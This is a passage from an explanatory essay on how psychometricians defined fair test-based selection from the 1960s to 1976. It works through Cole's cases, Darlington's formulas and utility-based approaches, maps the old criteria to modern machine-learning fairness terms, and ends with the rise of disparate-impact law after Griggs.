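Take two groups whose job performance has the usual bell-shaped distribution, with averages one standard deviation apart, and an employer who hires 40% of the higher group. The number of people Thorndike's rule requires from the lower group depends on what counts as acceptable work:

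| Pass point, relative to the higher group's average | Base rate, higher group | Base rate, lower group | Selection rate required for the lower group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations below | 98% | 84% | 34% |
| 0.7 below | 76% | 38% | 20% |
| At the average | 50% | 16% | 13% |
| 2 above | 2.3% | 0.1% | 2% |

People can do the arithmetic correctly and still disagree about whether a hiring rate is fair, because they set the pass point differently. An employer who hires 20% of the lower group can call this fair by setting the pass point at 0.7 standard deviations below the higher group's average. A critic who considers nearly all the applicants competent will say the figure should be 34%, and someone with very high standards will say the employer is already favoring the lower group.

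The same paper proposes a way to set the pass point. If the employer can accept 30% of all applicants, acceptable performance should be the level that 30% of all applicants could reach. The overall selection rate then equals the overall base rate, so under Thorndike's rule each group's selection rate equals its own base rate. This is the case, shown above, in which the constant ratio agrees with its converse.

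The drawback is that "acceptable" no longer describes the quality of the work. If the employer has twice as many vacancies next year, the pass point drops, and work that would have counted as a failure this year counts as a success. An employer may accept that, but a hospital probably shouldn't define a competent surgeon by the number of posts it has to fill.

### Parity by lottery

An institution can also satisfy some of these criteria without predicting who will succeed. A lottery that takes 40% of each group produces equal selection rates. It also satisfies equal opportunity, since capable people in both groups have the same 40% chance. A lottery with selection rates proportional to the groups' base rates satisfies the constant ratio. Linn's is the only criterion that no lottery can satisfy when base rates differ, because the people a lottery picks succeed at their group's base rate.

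Worse, an employer could select carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. It could use the test to choose 80 people from group A and draw 80 names at random from group B. The selection rates would match, but only 26 of the hires from group B would succeed, compared with 41 if the employer had used the test for group B too. The constant ratio has the same weakness. Lewis noted that it does not account for how well the test predicts, so an employer could comply while hiring majority and minority applicants with "vastly different probabilities of success".

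Lewis was writing about air traffic controller training, which trainees either passed or failed. If minority trainees started with a lower chance of passing, the gap that the selection rule had removed would reappear at the end of training. Cole's criterion gives some protection against this by making careless selection expensive. An employer who picked from group B at random would need 120 hires instead of 70 to give the group's capable applicants the same 60% chance of being hired.

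### Gaps that arise by chance

Selection can appear to violate any of these criteria by chance when one group is small. Lewis simulated 100 samples of 1,000 people from a single population and randomly labeled 100 people in each sample as the minority, so the test was equally fair to both groups. Even so, the majority's figure was sometimes up to 15% higher than the minority's on the constant ratio, and up to 20% higher on Cole's and Linn's criteria. Lewis found no statistical reason to prefer any of the three, and concluded that the choice had to depend on what the institution wanted fairness to achieve.

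### Old and new names

Machine learning researchers took up most of these criteria again in the 2010s under different names.

| Criterion | Name in the 1970s | Name in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | Quota model | Demographic parity or statistical parity |
| Constant ratio | Constant ratio model | No common name |
| Equal opportunity | Conditional probability model | Equality of opportunity, or equal true positive rates |
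| Equal success among those selected | Equal probability model | Predictive parity, or equal positive predictive value |

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt and colleagues introduced "equality of opportunity" in 2016, and Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that it is identical to Cole's 1973 criterion. Cole's criterion together with its converse is now called "equalized odds". Hutchinson and Mitchell found no common modern name for Thorndike's ratio.

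## Why the two usually cannot both hold

Thorndike saw in 1971 that his criterion would clash with Cleary's. Cleary's is based on each person's predicted performance, while Thorndike's is based on the distribution of performance in two groups. In a passage that Hutchinson and Mitchell quote, he wrote that the two "will always be in conflict". A recent review, *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), concludes more cautiously that strict group parity "often" requires treating similar people differently because of their group. "Often" is more accurate because the conflict depends on conditions that don't always hold.

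### The argument step by step

1. The distribution of predicted success differs between the two groups.
2. Prediction is imperfect, so some people with good predictions fail and some with poor predictions would have succeeded.
3. Individual parity requires one threshold of predicted success for everyone.
4. Group parity requires a stated quantity to be equal in both groups, such as the selection rate or the chance of selection for people who would succeed.
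5. With one threshold, that quantity usually differs between the groups. To equalize it, the institution has to use a different threshold for each group, and it then accepts some people while rejecting members of the other group who have equal or better predictions.

The first two steps are claims about applicants and tests. The third relies on the exchange argument as well as Guion's definition, which a lottery would also satisfy. Critics of the whole argument tend to question whether two people with equal predictions have equal cases, or whether unequal error rates are a sign of unfairness.

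The fifth step needs a proof. Let p be an applicant's probability of success, and suppose that these probabilities are accurate in both groups. The institution selects everyone whose p is above a threshold t. Three numbers then describe the result for each group:

- the selection rate, which is the share of the group with p above t;
- the base rate, which is the average of p over the whole group;
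- the share of the group that gets a place and succeeds, which is the sum of p over the people above t, divided by the size of the group.

All four versions of group parity use only three numbers from each group: the share selected, the share who would succeed, and the share who are selected and would succeed. Equal selection rates compares the share selected across groups, and the constant ratio divides that share by the share who would succeed. Equal opportunity divides the share who are selected and would succeed by the share who would succeed, and equal success among those selected divides it by the share selected. If p, the probability of success, has the same distribution in both groups, all three numbers match and every version holds. If the distributions differ, the numbers can match only by coincidence.

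In the most common pattern, the ratio of group A to group B applicants rises steadily with p, the probability of success. A larger share of group A is then above any threshold, so group A has the higher selection rate. Group A also has the higher selection rate among people who would succeed. The number of these people at each level of p is the number of applicants times p. Multiplying both groups by the same p leaves the ratio of A to B at that level unchanged, so the ratio still rises with p.

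The conflict with equal selection rates does not depend on step 2. Even a perfect test would select different shares of two groups if the groups differed in the share of people who could succeed. Imperfect prediction matters for the other three versions, which refer to success.

#### Equal treatment at every level, unequal totals

A procedure can treat equally able people identically and still reject capable members of one group more often. Borsboom and colleagues give an example with two levels of ability, both high enough for the job. In group L, 80% of people are at the lower level and 20% at the higher one, and in group H the proportions are reversed. The test wrongly rejects 16% of people at the lower level and 2% at the higher level, whichever group they belong to. It therefore rejects 0.8 × 16% + 0.2 × 2%, or 13%, of group L, but only 5% of group H.

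Nobody in the example does worse than an equally able person from the other group. But capable members of group L are more often close to the cutoff, where a little bad luck on the test is enough for rejection. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup changes when we combine the subgroups.

The example compares people with equal ability, while individual parity compares people with equal predictions. So the conflict can arise even when institutions don't use predictions to decide who counts as equal. It would also arise with a test that measured ability in exactly the same way in both groups.

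### Case B worked through

In Cole's Case B, which she took from Thorndike, both groups have the same regression line, as researchers often found, but minority applicants average lower on the test and the criterion. As in Case A, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. Test scores have a standard deviation of 1 in each group and average −1 for the minority and 0 for the majority. The correlation between score and performance is .50, and the common regression line is Ŷ = 0.5X.

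The pass point is 0 on the performance scale, which is the majority's average, so 50% of majority applicants would succeed. The minority's average performance is −0.5, and 30.85% would succeed. The standard error of estimate is √(1 − .25) = .866, so the chance of success for an applicant with score x is

Φ(0.5x / .866) = Φ(0.577x).

Under individual parity, the college needs the single cutoff c at which it fills its places:

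100 × P(score > c, minority) + 400 × P(score > c, majority) = 100

The solution is c = .71, and an applicant with that score has a 66% chance of success. The other rules require two cutoffs, which must also fill 100 places.

| Rule | Cutoff, minority | Cutoff, majority | Selection rate, minority | Selection rate, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual parity | .71 | .71 | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Constant ratio | .11 | .78 | 13.3% | 21.6% |
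| Equal opportunity | −.02 | .81 | 16.4% | 20.9% |
| Equal selection rates | −.16 | .84 | 20% | 20% |

These are Cole's figures, slightly rounded (the 4.5% is closer to 4.4%). Linn's criterion, which requires equal success rates among those selected, moves the numbers the other way. With one cutoff, 74% of admitted minority students and 76% of admitted majority students succeed. To close that gap, the college would have to raise the minority cutoff to about .88 and admit only three minority applicants.

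The next table shows the drawbacks of each rule under the same assumptions. It gives the chance of selection for applicants who would succeed, then the chance of success for the last person admitted from each group.

| Rule | Capable applicants selected, minority | Capable applicants selected, majority | Last admitted succeeds, minority | Last admitted succeeds, majority | Successes per 100 places |
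|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual parity | 10% | 37% | 66% | 66% | 76.3 |
| Constant ratio | 27% | 34% | 53% | 67% | 75.6 |
| Equal opportunity | 32% | 32% | 50% | 68% | 75.0 |
| Equal selection rates | 38% | 31% | 46% | 69% | 74.3 |

About 31 minority applicants would succeed if admitted, and under individual parity the college admits three of them. It admits 73 of the 200 majority applicants who would succeed. A capable minority applicant therefore has a 10% chance of a place, compared with 37% for a capable majority applicant.

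Equal opportunity gives capable applicants from both groups a 32% chance of admission. But the last minority applicant admitted has a 50% chance of success, while the college rejects majority applicants with chances as high as 68%. One of those majority applicants could fairly complain that the college preferred someone with worse prospects. If the college kept the single cutoff, a capable minority applicant could complain just as fairly about having a 10% chance of admission.

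Switching from one rule to the other reassigns only 12 of the 100 places. About eight of the 12 majority applicants who lose their places would have succeeded, compared with a little under seven of the 12 minority applicants who replace them, so the college loses about one success per 100 places. The institution therefore has little at stake in Case B, and the dispute is mainly about the applicants' claims. A defender of individual parity can't rely much on efficiency here and has to rely more on the moral case for treating equal predictions equally.

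Under individual parity, capable minority applicants' chances of admission depend heavily on how well the test predicts performance. Suppose the base rates stay the same but the correlation is .30, as for the GATB, and the college predicts performance separately for each group. It would admit about 1% of minority applicants. Those who could succeed would have a 2% chance of a place, compared with 32% for capable majority applicants.

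### Darlington's four formulas

Darlington used correlations to put Cleary's regression lines and Thorndike's proportions into common terms. With G for group membership, X for the predictor (the test score) and Y for the criterion, he asked how strongly G may correlate with X for a test to count as fair. Hutchinson and Mitchell set out his four answers. The last column of this table applies them to Case B with all 500 applicants combined, where the correlation is .196 between group and criterion and .528 between predictor and criterion.

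| Darlington's definition | Required correlation between group and predictor | Value in Case B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cleary's criterion | r(G,X) = r(G,Y) / r(X,Y) | .371 |
| 2. Thorndike's criterion | r(G,X) = r(G,Y) | .196 |
| 3. Close to Cole's criterion | r(G,X) = r(G,Y) × r(X,Y) | .104 |
| 4. No correlation with group | r(G,X) = 0 | 0 |

The actual correlation between group and test score in Case B is .371. The test therefore meets Cleary's criterion exactly and fails the other three.

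Darlington derived the third formula by treating the test score as something that performance and group membership might each affect, rather than as a predictor of performance. A test is fair in this sense if group membership is unrelated to the score among people who perform equally well. Cole noted that her own criterion satisfies this definition, though she arrived at that criterion by considering the rights of applicants.

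The proof that the definitions conflict is short. Definitions 1 and 2 agree only if

r(G,Y) / r(X,Y) = r(G,Y), or r(G,Y) × (1 − r(X,Y)) = 0.

One of the two factors must be zero, so either the test predicts performance perfectly (r(X,Y) = 1) or performance is uncorrelated with group (r(G,Y) = 0). Comparing definitions 2 and 3 leads to the same equation. Definition 4 agrees with the others only in the second case, since a perfect test would still correlate with group whenever performance does.

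Under these formulas, a weaker test also makes the conflict worse. If the correlation between test and criterion in Case B were only .30, Cleary's definition would require a correlation of .65 between group and test score, while the third definition would allow only .06. If the correlation between test and criterion were below .196, Cleary's definition would require a correlation above 1 between group and test score, which is impossible, so no test that weak could have the same regression line in both groups.

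Darlington's second condition is not enough to prevent a conflict in actual selection. Hutchinson and Mitchell believe that translating the criteria into correlations requires a multivariate normal distribution, and a variable with only two values, such as minority and majority, cannot have one. Correlations also summarize all the scores, while an institution selects at a particular cutoff. In Cole's Case C, group membership correlates with neither the test nor the criterion, so all four of Darlington's formulas hold, yet a single threshold of predicted success still admits very few minority applicants.

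### When the conflict disappears

#### The same distribution of predicted success

The safest exception is when two groups have the same distribution of predicted success, which is possible even if their test scores differ. In Cole's Case A, where minority applicants outperform majority applicants with the same score, predicting from separate regression lines makes these distributions identical. In both groups, applicants who would succeed then have a 31% chance of admission, and the last person admitted has a 69% chance of success. Individual parity and all four versions of group parity hold together.

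#### Perfect prediction

Perfect prediction reconciles individual parity with the constant ratio, equal opportunity and equal success among those selected, provided that success is all that matters. Suppose the college in Case B knew which 31 minority and 200 majority applicants would succeed. Since all 231 would be equally certain to succeed, the college could fill its 100 places by drawing lots among them. Each would have a 43% chance of admission, and everyone admitted would succeed. The selection rates would be 13.4% for minority applicants and 21.7% for majority applicants, almost exactly what the constant ratio required with the imperfect test.

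Equal selection rates still conflict with individual parity. The college could admit 20% of each group without taking anyone who would fail, by choosing 20 of the 31 capable minority applicants and 80 of the 200 capable majority applicants. But a capable minority applicant would have a 65% chance of admission and an equally capable majority applicant a 40% chance, so the college would be treating people with identical predictions differently because of their group.

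The proviso about success matters because many colleges want the best students and would not draw lots among everyone able to pass. If the college in Case B could predict performance exactly and admitted the top 100 applicants, it would take 10.4% of the minority and 22.4% of the majority, all of whom would pass. But it would admit 34% of the minority applicants able to pass and 45% of the majority applicants able to pass, so neither the constant ratio nor equal opportunity would be met. For a college that ranks by performance, perfect prediction removes the conflict only if there are exactly as many places as applicants who would succeed.

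#### Equal base rates

Equal base rates do not ensure that both kinds of parity hold when prediction is less precise in one group. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) proved this for a simple model in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*. True quality has the same normal distribution in both groups, but the employer's estimates of it contain more random error for one group. As with any weak test, predictions for that group stay closer to the average.

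An employer who hires the candidates with the highest predicted quality therefore hires a smaller share of the noisier group than of the other group when hiring less than half of all candidates, and a larger share when hiring more than half. At exactly half, the shares are equal.

Even then, another version of group parity can fail. In the earlier example, half of each group would succeed, and the test had a correlation of .60 in group A and .30 in group B. An employer who hires half of all applicants takes 50% of each group, so equal selection rates and the constant ratio both hold. But of the people who would succeed, the employer hires 70% in group A and only 60% in group B, which violates equal opportunity.

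In the same model, requiring equal selection rates can improve hiring without resolving the conflict. If the employer ranks people by their raw estimates, ignoring that one group's are noisier, equal selection rates always raise the average quality of those hired, unless the employer hires exactly half. Very high estimates from the noisier group owe more to luck, so when jobs are scarce the employer hires too many of these candidates. But ranking by raw estimates already violates individual parity, because people from different groups with the same estimate have different expected quality. An employer who knew how noisy the estimates were could do better still by correcting them.

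#### Coincidences at one cutoff

Two different distributions can also happen to have the same share of people above a particular threshold. For example, one group may have a lower average but a wider spread, and so a larger share of people at both extremes. Selection rates can then be equal at that threshold even though the groups differ at almost every other one.

Selection may satisfy one criterion by coincidence and still fail others. Borsboom and colleagues extended their analysis to groups that differ in both average ability and spread, again with a test that measures ability in the same way in each. They proved that a single cutoff cannot equalize across the groups both the chance that capable people are selected (Cole's criterion) and the chance that everyone else is rejected (its converse). Theorems from the 2010s establish related conflicts for risk scores, some of which arise even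 without a cutoff. If a college uses a cutoff, selection rates that happen to match can easily stop matching, because the cutoff moves whenever the number of places or applicants changes.

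## Sawyer, Cole and Cole and the turn to explicit values

By the mid-1970s psychometricians had several criteria of fair selection, a proof that they conflict, and no agreed way to choose among them. The *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted its entire March 1976 issue to the problem. Petersen and Novick opened it with a long review of the existing models, in which they objected that a group criterion usually conflicts with its own converse. Lee Cronbach, Darlington and Linn replied. Sawyer, Cole and Cole contributed a paper on utilities, and Novick and Petersen wrote a rejoinder. The contributors came from a small circle, and Cole had thanked both James Cole and Novick for their suggestions in her 1972 report.

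By then many in the field thought that every fairness criterion contains a value judgment, and that anyone using the criterion should state that judgment. In Hutchinson and Mitchell's account, Cleary had treated bias as a property of the test, while Thorndike, Linn and Cole had treated fairness as a property of how an institution uses the test. The utility approach shifted the question to what the institution is trying to achieve.

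### Two aims in one decision model

Sawyer, Cole and Cole described a conflict between maximizing success and equalizing opportunity. An institution that wants as many successes as possible from the places it has to fill will follow individual parity, while one that wants people who would succeed to have the same chance of selection in each group will follow group parity. In a passage that Hutchinson and Mitchell quote, Sawyer, Cole and Cole wrote that "the success maximization procedures based on individual parity do not produce equal opportunity", and that the procedures that equalize opportunity do not maximize success.

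In Case B, both groups have the same regression line but minority applicants average lower. Equal opportunity gave the college about one fewer success per 100 places than the single cutoff did, but the single cutoff gave capable minority applicants a far smaller chance of admission than capable majority applicants.

Sawyer, Cole and Cole put both aims into one decision model, in which the selector assigns a utility to each outcome and chooses the rule with the highest expected total. If every success counts as 1 and everything else as 0, the best rule is the single threshold of individual parity. For equal opportunity to be the best rule, the selector has to count some successes more than others or value something besides the number of successes. The two sides can therefore agree on the calculations and still disagree about which outcomes to value and how much.

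### From values to cutoffs

The method predates the dispute. *Decision-Theoretic Approach to Personnel Selection* (Roach, 1984), a review for the U.S. Air Force, traces it from the economics of consumer choice, through game theory, to a 1957 book in which Cronbach and Goldine Gleser applied it to personnel decisions. *An Expected Utility Model for "Optimal" Selection* (Petersen, 1976) credits its use for fair selection to Petersen's own 1974 work and to a 1975 paper by Alan Gross and Wen-huey Su. The fullest derivation is in *A Decision Theory Approach to the Problem of Fair Selection* (Su, 1976), a dissertation that Gross supervised at the City University of New York.

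The selector puts a value on each cell of the two-by-two table, but only two differences affect the decision. Let S be how much better it is to select than to reject a person who would succeed, and let F be how much better it is to reject than to select a person who would fail. Selecting someone with probability of success p, instead of rejecting that person, then brings an expected gain of

pS − (1 − p)F.

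With unlimited places, the selector should take everyone for whom this is positive, that is, everyone with p above F / (S + F). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. An employer with unlimited openings who insists on a 70% chance of success is acting as if hiring someone who fails were about 2.3 times as bad as rejecting someone who would have succeeded.

With a fixed number of places, the selector ranks applicants by expected gain and fills the places from the top. The exchange argument for a single threshold works here too, with gains in place of probabilities, so at the best cutoffs the last people admitted from each group bring equal gains:

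p₁S₁ − (1 − p₁)F₁ = p₂S₂ − (1 − p₂)F₂,

where 1 stands for the minority and 2 for the majority.

If S and F are the same in both groups, this reduces to p₁ = p₂, which is Einhorn and Bass's rule. So the thresholds of predicted success differ between groups only if the values do, though different values can still produce equal thresholds by coincidence. A group's base rate and the test's accuracy affect who clears the threshold and how high it must be to fill the places, but they don't justify having two thresholds. Su also checked Cleary's rule against Cole's cases and found that it came close to equal values in all of them. The gap was largest in Case C, where the last minority applicant admitted had a 69% chance of success and the last majority applicant 75%.

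Su tried six sets of values on each of 243 invented combinations of test accuracy, pass point and number of places, for 1,458 cases in all. The next table applies four of the six sets to Case B. A majority-group success counts as 1 and a majority-group failure as −1 throughout.

| Value of a minority success | Cost of a minority failure | Selection rate, minority | Selection rate, majority |
|---|---|---|---|
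| 1 | 1 | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 10% | 22% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 12% | 22% |
| 2 | 1 | 21% | 20% |

A college that counts each minority success double ends up with nearly equal selection rates, even though that was not its aim. The results are sensitive to the weight chosen. Raising it from 1.5 to 2 adds nine minority students to a class of 100, and few committees could say with confidence which weight reflects their values.

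### Reading the values back out of a criterion

Su also ran the calculation in the other direction. A college that follows Cole's criterion doesn't state any values, but its cutoffs imply some. In Case B, equal opportunity admits minority applicants down to a chance of success of about .50 and majority applicants down to about .68. Suppose that only successes count, so that F is zero, and that a minority success is worth w majority successes. The gains at the two cutoffs are equal when

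.50 × w = .68 × 1, so w = .68 / .50 ≈ 1.4.

The college is choosing as if one minority success were worth about 1.4 majority successes.

Other values fit the same two cutoffs. If a failure in either group is as bad as a majority success is good, the weight on a minority success rises to about 1.7. A college could also value all successes equally and treat a minority failure as a little over a quarter as bad as a majority one. Or it could add a flat bonus of .18 of a success for each minority applicant admitted, whatever the outcome. The cutoffs give one equation, so they don't show which of these values the college holds.

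Identifying the values implied by admissions is harder still at real institutions. Su looked for these values at City, Hunter, Brooklyn and Queens Colleges, four senior colleges of the City University of New York. She did not know what information the central admissions office used, and warned that the selection procedures she analyzed might be hypothetical.

There is a reason to prefer the 1.4, at least for Cole's criterion. Suppose the college wants as many successes as possible while giving capable applicants the same chance of admission in each group. The usual method for such problems attaches a weight, μ, to the gap between the two chances. Case B has about 31 capable minority applicants and 200 capable majority applicants, so admitting one more capable applicant raises the minority rate by 1/31 or the majority rate by 1/200. A minority success is then worth 1 + μ/31 and a majority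 success 1 − μ/200. The cutoffs in Case B correspond to a μ of about 9.5, which makes these values 1.31 and .95, again a ratio of about 1.4.

The constant ratio and equal selection rates both compare how many people get in, so they give a bonus to each minority applicant admitted, whether or not that person succeeds. In Case B this bonus is about a seventh of the value of one success for the constant ratio and a little over a fifth for equal selection rates. Under Cole's criterion, by contrast, the bonus grows with the applicant's chance of success, which fits her insistence that she was offering an opportunity to succeed.

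#### Does the weight express a value?

Su objected that these implied values depend on the data. The table shows the weight on a minority success under equal opportunity in Cole's cases, again assuming that only successes count. The chances in the table come from Su.

| Case | Minority group, compared with the majority | Last minority applicant admitted succeeds | Last majority applicant admitted succeeds | Implied weight |
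|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Same base rate, same accuracy of prediction | 68% | 68% | 1.0 |
| B | Lower base rate | 49% | 68% | 1.4 |
| C | Same base rate, weaker prediction | 55% | 82% | 1.5 |
| D | Lower base rate, weaker prediction | 25% | 73% | 2.9 |
| E | Lower base rate, stronger prediction | 39% | 63% | 1.6 |
| D reversed | Higher base rate, stronger prediction | 70% | 24% | 0.3 |

Buying a different test does not lead a college to change the value it places on a minority success from 2.9 majority successes to 1.4. Su concluded that a selector who adopts a criterion without stating values may act on values incompatible with the selector's own goals.

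This objection seems only half as strong as Su made it. A delivery company that charges one price everywhere spends more on a parcel to a remote island than on one across town, but that doesn't mean it prefers islanders. It is keeping a promise that costs more to keep in some places. Cole's criterion can be read the same way, as a commitment to capable applicants that requires more when the test serves them badly. On this reading, the weights measure what the commitment requires. Because the model adds up values one applicant at a time, it can represent a concern for equality between two rates only as a weight on an applicant's success.

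The size of the trade-off still matters. In Case D, at the margin, the college gives up almost three majority successes for each minority success it gains. Someone who supports equal opportunity in Case B, where the ratio is 1.4 to 1, might reasonably hesitate in Case D, but wouldn't know there was a reason to without doing Su's calculation.

### The replies, and Novick and Petersen's rejoinder

Linn, whose own criterion was one of those under review, wrote that "values are implicit in the models" and that the field needed to deal with them explicitly. Thorndike had similarly said in 1974 that a person's value system is "deeply involved" in any judgment of what counts as fair use of a test.

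Darlington had been asking for explicit values since 1971. His 1976 reply defended what he called "rational" selection and offered two new methods for it. He had originally proposed asking whether a test is "culturally optimal" instead of whether it is fair. Under that proposal, the institution first decides, as a matter of policy, how much lower a minority applicant's performance can be while the applicant remains as desirable as a majority applicant. It then uses statistics to predict each applicant's performance, adds that allowance, k, to the predictions for minority applicants, and selects from the top.

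Darlington's allowance also avoids a weakness of the threshold model, which assigns the same value to a brilliant student and a barely adequate one. In Case B, Cole set k at half a standard deviation of performance and found that the college would take 20% of each group. With the same allowance in Case D, it would take about 5% of minority applicants, compared with 17% under her own criterion. Darlington's rule holds the value constant across cases and lets the result vary, while Cole's does the reverse.

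Cronbach's reply was titled "Equity in Selection: Where Psychometrics and Political Philosophy Meet". If the choice of utilities belongs partly to political philosophy, a psychometrician has no special authority to make it. Cronbach also had long experience with the practical problem of estimating utilities. According to Roach, he and Gleser had called estimating costs the "Achilles' Heel" of utility in personnel decisions.

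Novick and Petersen wanted to drop the group criteria. They thought talk of culture-fairness and group parity hid the real task, which was to find "some rational basis for providing compensatory treatment for the disadvantaged". They proposed instead to maximize expected utility while recognizing a "high social utility in equalizing opportunity and reducing disadvantage".

Su reports that Novick and Petersen considered selection in which white Americans are the majority and Japanese or Chinese Americans the minority, and found that Thorndike's and Cole's criteria would lower the cutoff for the white applicants. Novick and Petersen regarded this result as absurd because it makes access harder for a minority that has suffered discrimination. Case D reversed is a numerical version of this example, with a minority that has the higher base rate and a weight of 0.3 on each minority success.

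The result is absurd only if the criterion is meant to compensate minorities. Cole's stated purpose was that a capable applicant's chances should not depend on group membership, and that applies equally to capable white applicants. The example does show that equal opportunity in Cole's sense is a different goal from compensation for past wrongs, and that an institution seeking compensation should not expect equal opportunity to achieve it. The utility approach is more flexible here because its formula does not require the two groups to be races. A college that wants to compensate for disadvantage could attach the extra value to growing up poor.

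### What explicit values leave undecided

Su acknowledged that someone who agrees with the values will consider the procedure fair, while someone who disagrees may call it unfair. She therefore concluded that a universal procedure for fair selection "can never exist".

The method therefore gives no grounds for rejecting bad values, whereas the group criteria at least rule out some policies. An employer in the 1950s who placed no value on the success of black workers could have set S₁ to zero, correctly calculated that no black applicant offered a positive expected gain, and rejected them all without inconsistency. Critics of that employer need a reason from outside decision theory why a black worker's success should count.

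Su also considered who should assign the utilities. She pointed out that institutions and applicants rank the same outcomes differently. A college may prefer rejecting a student who would have passed to admitting one who will fail, while the applicant would usually rather have the chance. She suggested that a committee of faculty and students set the values in a college, and a committee of personnel staff and managers in a business. Neither committee includes rejected applicants, who bear much of the harm from a bad choice.

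Such committees would find the work hard. Su acknowledged that people struggle to put numbers on outcomes and give different answers when asked again, and she suggested scaling methods that treat these inconsistencies as error. Roach counted 16 utility models for personnel selection proposed since 1939, but also noted Guion's 1967 complaint that Cronbach and Gleser's book seemed to have had little effect on how employers select people.

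One benefit of publishing the values is that people can argue with them. A rejected applicant can do little with a cutoff of .81. If the college has announced that it counts some successes as 1.4 and others as 1, the applicant knows what the college believes and can demand a reason. That may be good for public debate, but it also gives a college a motive to keep its values vague.

### Hunter and Schmidt's three ethical positions

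The utility papers proposed that institutions state their values but did not describe what a coherent set would be. John Hunter and Frank Schmidt took up that question in a 1976 *Psychological Bulletin* article. They distinguished three ethical positions, which they called unqualified individualism, qualified individualism and quotas, and asked which statistical definition of fairness went with each.

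**Unqualified individualism** holds that an institution should select the people with the best predicted performance and use whatever information improves the prediction, even if that information is race or sex. On this view, ignoring valid information treats some individuals worse than their predicted performance warrants. The position supports Cleary's rule with a separate regression equation for each group, or Einhorn and Bass's version of that rule.

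**Qualified individualism** also selects on predicted performance but forbids the use of race, sex and similar characteristics, even where they would improve prediction. It therefore calls for a single prediction equation for everyone. If the groups' regression lines differ, that equation is biased by Cleary's definition, and a qualified individualist has to accept that bias.

Supporters of **quotas** hold that each group should have its fair share of places, usually measured by its share of the population or of the applicants. If the measure is its share of the applicants, the matching criterion is equal selection rates.

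The two kinds of individualism can lead to very different selections. In Cole's Case A, minority applicants average one standard deviation lower on the test but perform as well as the majority. An unqualified individualist uses a separate equation for each group and admits 20% of each. A qualified individualist must ignore group membership and rank everyone by score, so the cutoff is .71 for all and only 4.5% of minority applicants are admitted. A minority applicant who scores .70 is then rejected despite an 84% chance of success, while a majority applicant who scores .71 is admitted with a 66% chance. In the more common pattern, a single prediction line for both groups overpredicts minority performance, so the ban on using race helps minority applicants.

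To "treat people as individuals" can mean making the most accurate judgment of each person or refusing to judge anyone by group membership. These two policies agree only when group membership adds nothing to the prediction.

Thorndike's and Cole's criteria fit awkwardly into the scheme. Both resemble quotas because they lead to different cutoffs for different groups, and Thorndike's does fix each group's share of the places. But neither bases a group's share of places on its share of the population. Cole's criterion starts from a claim that a capable person has, and it considers groups only because the institution can measure that person's chances at the group level. Sorting every view into individualism or proportional representation therefore tends to miss the position that Sawyer, Cole and Cole contrasted with individual parity.

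Camilli describes a different complaint about unqualified individualism, that it lacks any moral impetus for social change. Under it, selectors judge applicants as they arrive, whatever schooling they have had. Camilli contrasts it with the idea that people with similar talents should have similar life chances, and with the more radical idea that all children should grow up with the same material and cultural advantages. An individualist could support both ideas and still want colleges to select by predicted performance, arguing that admissions offices are poorly placed to remedy childhood disadvantage, but this argument depends on someone else remedying it.

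Hunter and Schmidt did not think anyone could choose among the three positions on statistical grounds. They also argued that statistics could not define fair use of a test without a causal account of why scores and performance differ. Poor schools, a biased supervisor or a badly written test can each produce the same pair of regression lines for two groups, and what an institution should do surely depends on which of these is the cause.

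### Why the research stopped

According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, work on quantitative definitions of fairness seems to have stopped immediately after the 1976 issue. They attribute this to the number of competing definitions, which left little clarity about when to prefer one to another. The papers themselves suggest a further reason. If the choice among criteria depends on values, a new criterion or theorem will not settle it, and psychometricians who accept this have little left to contribute through their expertise.

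Researchers moved on to a more tractable problem, bias in individual test questions. In 1979 Janice Scheuneman proposed that a question is unbiased if people of the same ability have the same chance of answering it correctly, whatever their group. Researchers usually use the total test score as the measure of ability. A test company can therefore run the analysis with data it already has, without tracking how test takers later do at work or in college, and it can delete a question that fails.

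Question-by-question analysis cannot detect bias that affects every question equally, because the total score is then biased too, and comparing people with equal totals will not reveal it. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights made this point in 1993 and concluded that the method was acceptable only for tests that had already passed a check for differential prediction, meaning over- or underprediction of a group's performance. It also found that most testing experts preferred differential prediction as their main definition of bias. The profession had returned to something close to Cleary's 1966 definition. A test company could use that definition to check whether its predictions were accurate for each group, but it did not settle whom a college should admit when the predictions were accurate and unequal.

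In a 2001 retrospective quoted by Hutchinson and Mitchell, Cole called the results of the whole effort "ultimately disappointing". Researchers had found no generally agreed method for deciding whether a test is fair and no clear procedures for avoiding unfairness, and the profession's views of fairness were often at odds with the public's. Her verdict is right if the hope was for a technical test of fairness. But by 1976 Linn, Darlington, Novick and Petersen had given reasons to think that no such test could exist, and institutions went on selecting people without answering the question those writers had put to them.

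## Group-adjusted test scores and American law

American employers, unlike psychometricians, had to choose between individual and group parity, because the Supreme Court had made them answerable for how their tests affected different racial groups. In the 1980s the federal employment service tried ranking job seekers only against others of their own racial group. Congress banned the practice in 1991.

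### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

The Court made this ruling in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, an electric company, required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. The requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants and employees, and neither requirement was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because Congress had directed Title VII at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". The lower courts' finding was controversial. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) notes that the company had rigidly segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect.

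*Griggs* made employers liable for disparate impact, which means an employer can break the law by applying the same rule to everyone if that rule excludes more members of one group. Title VII also prohibits disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic.

A disparate-impact case has three steps, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991. First, the plaintiff must show, by comparing groups, that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

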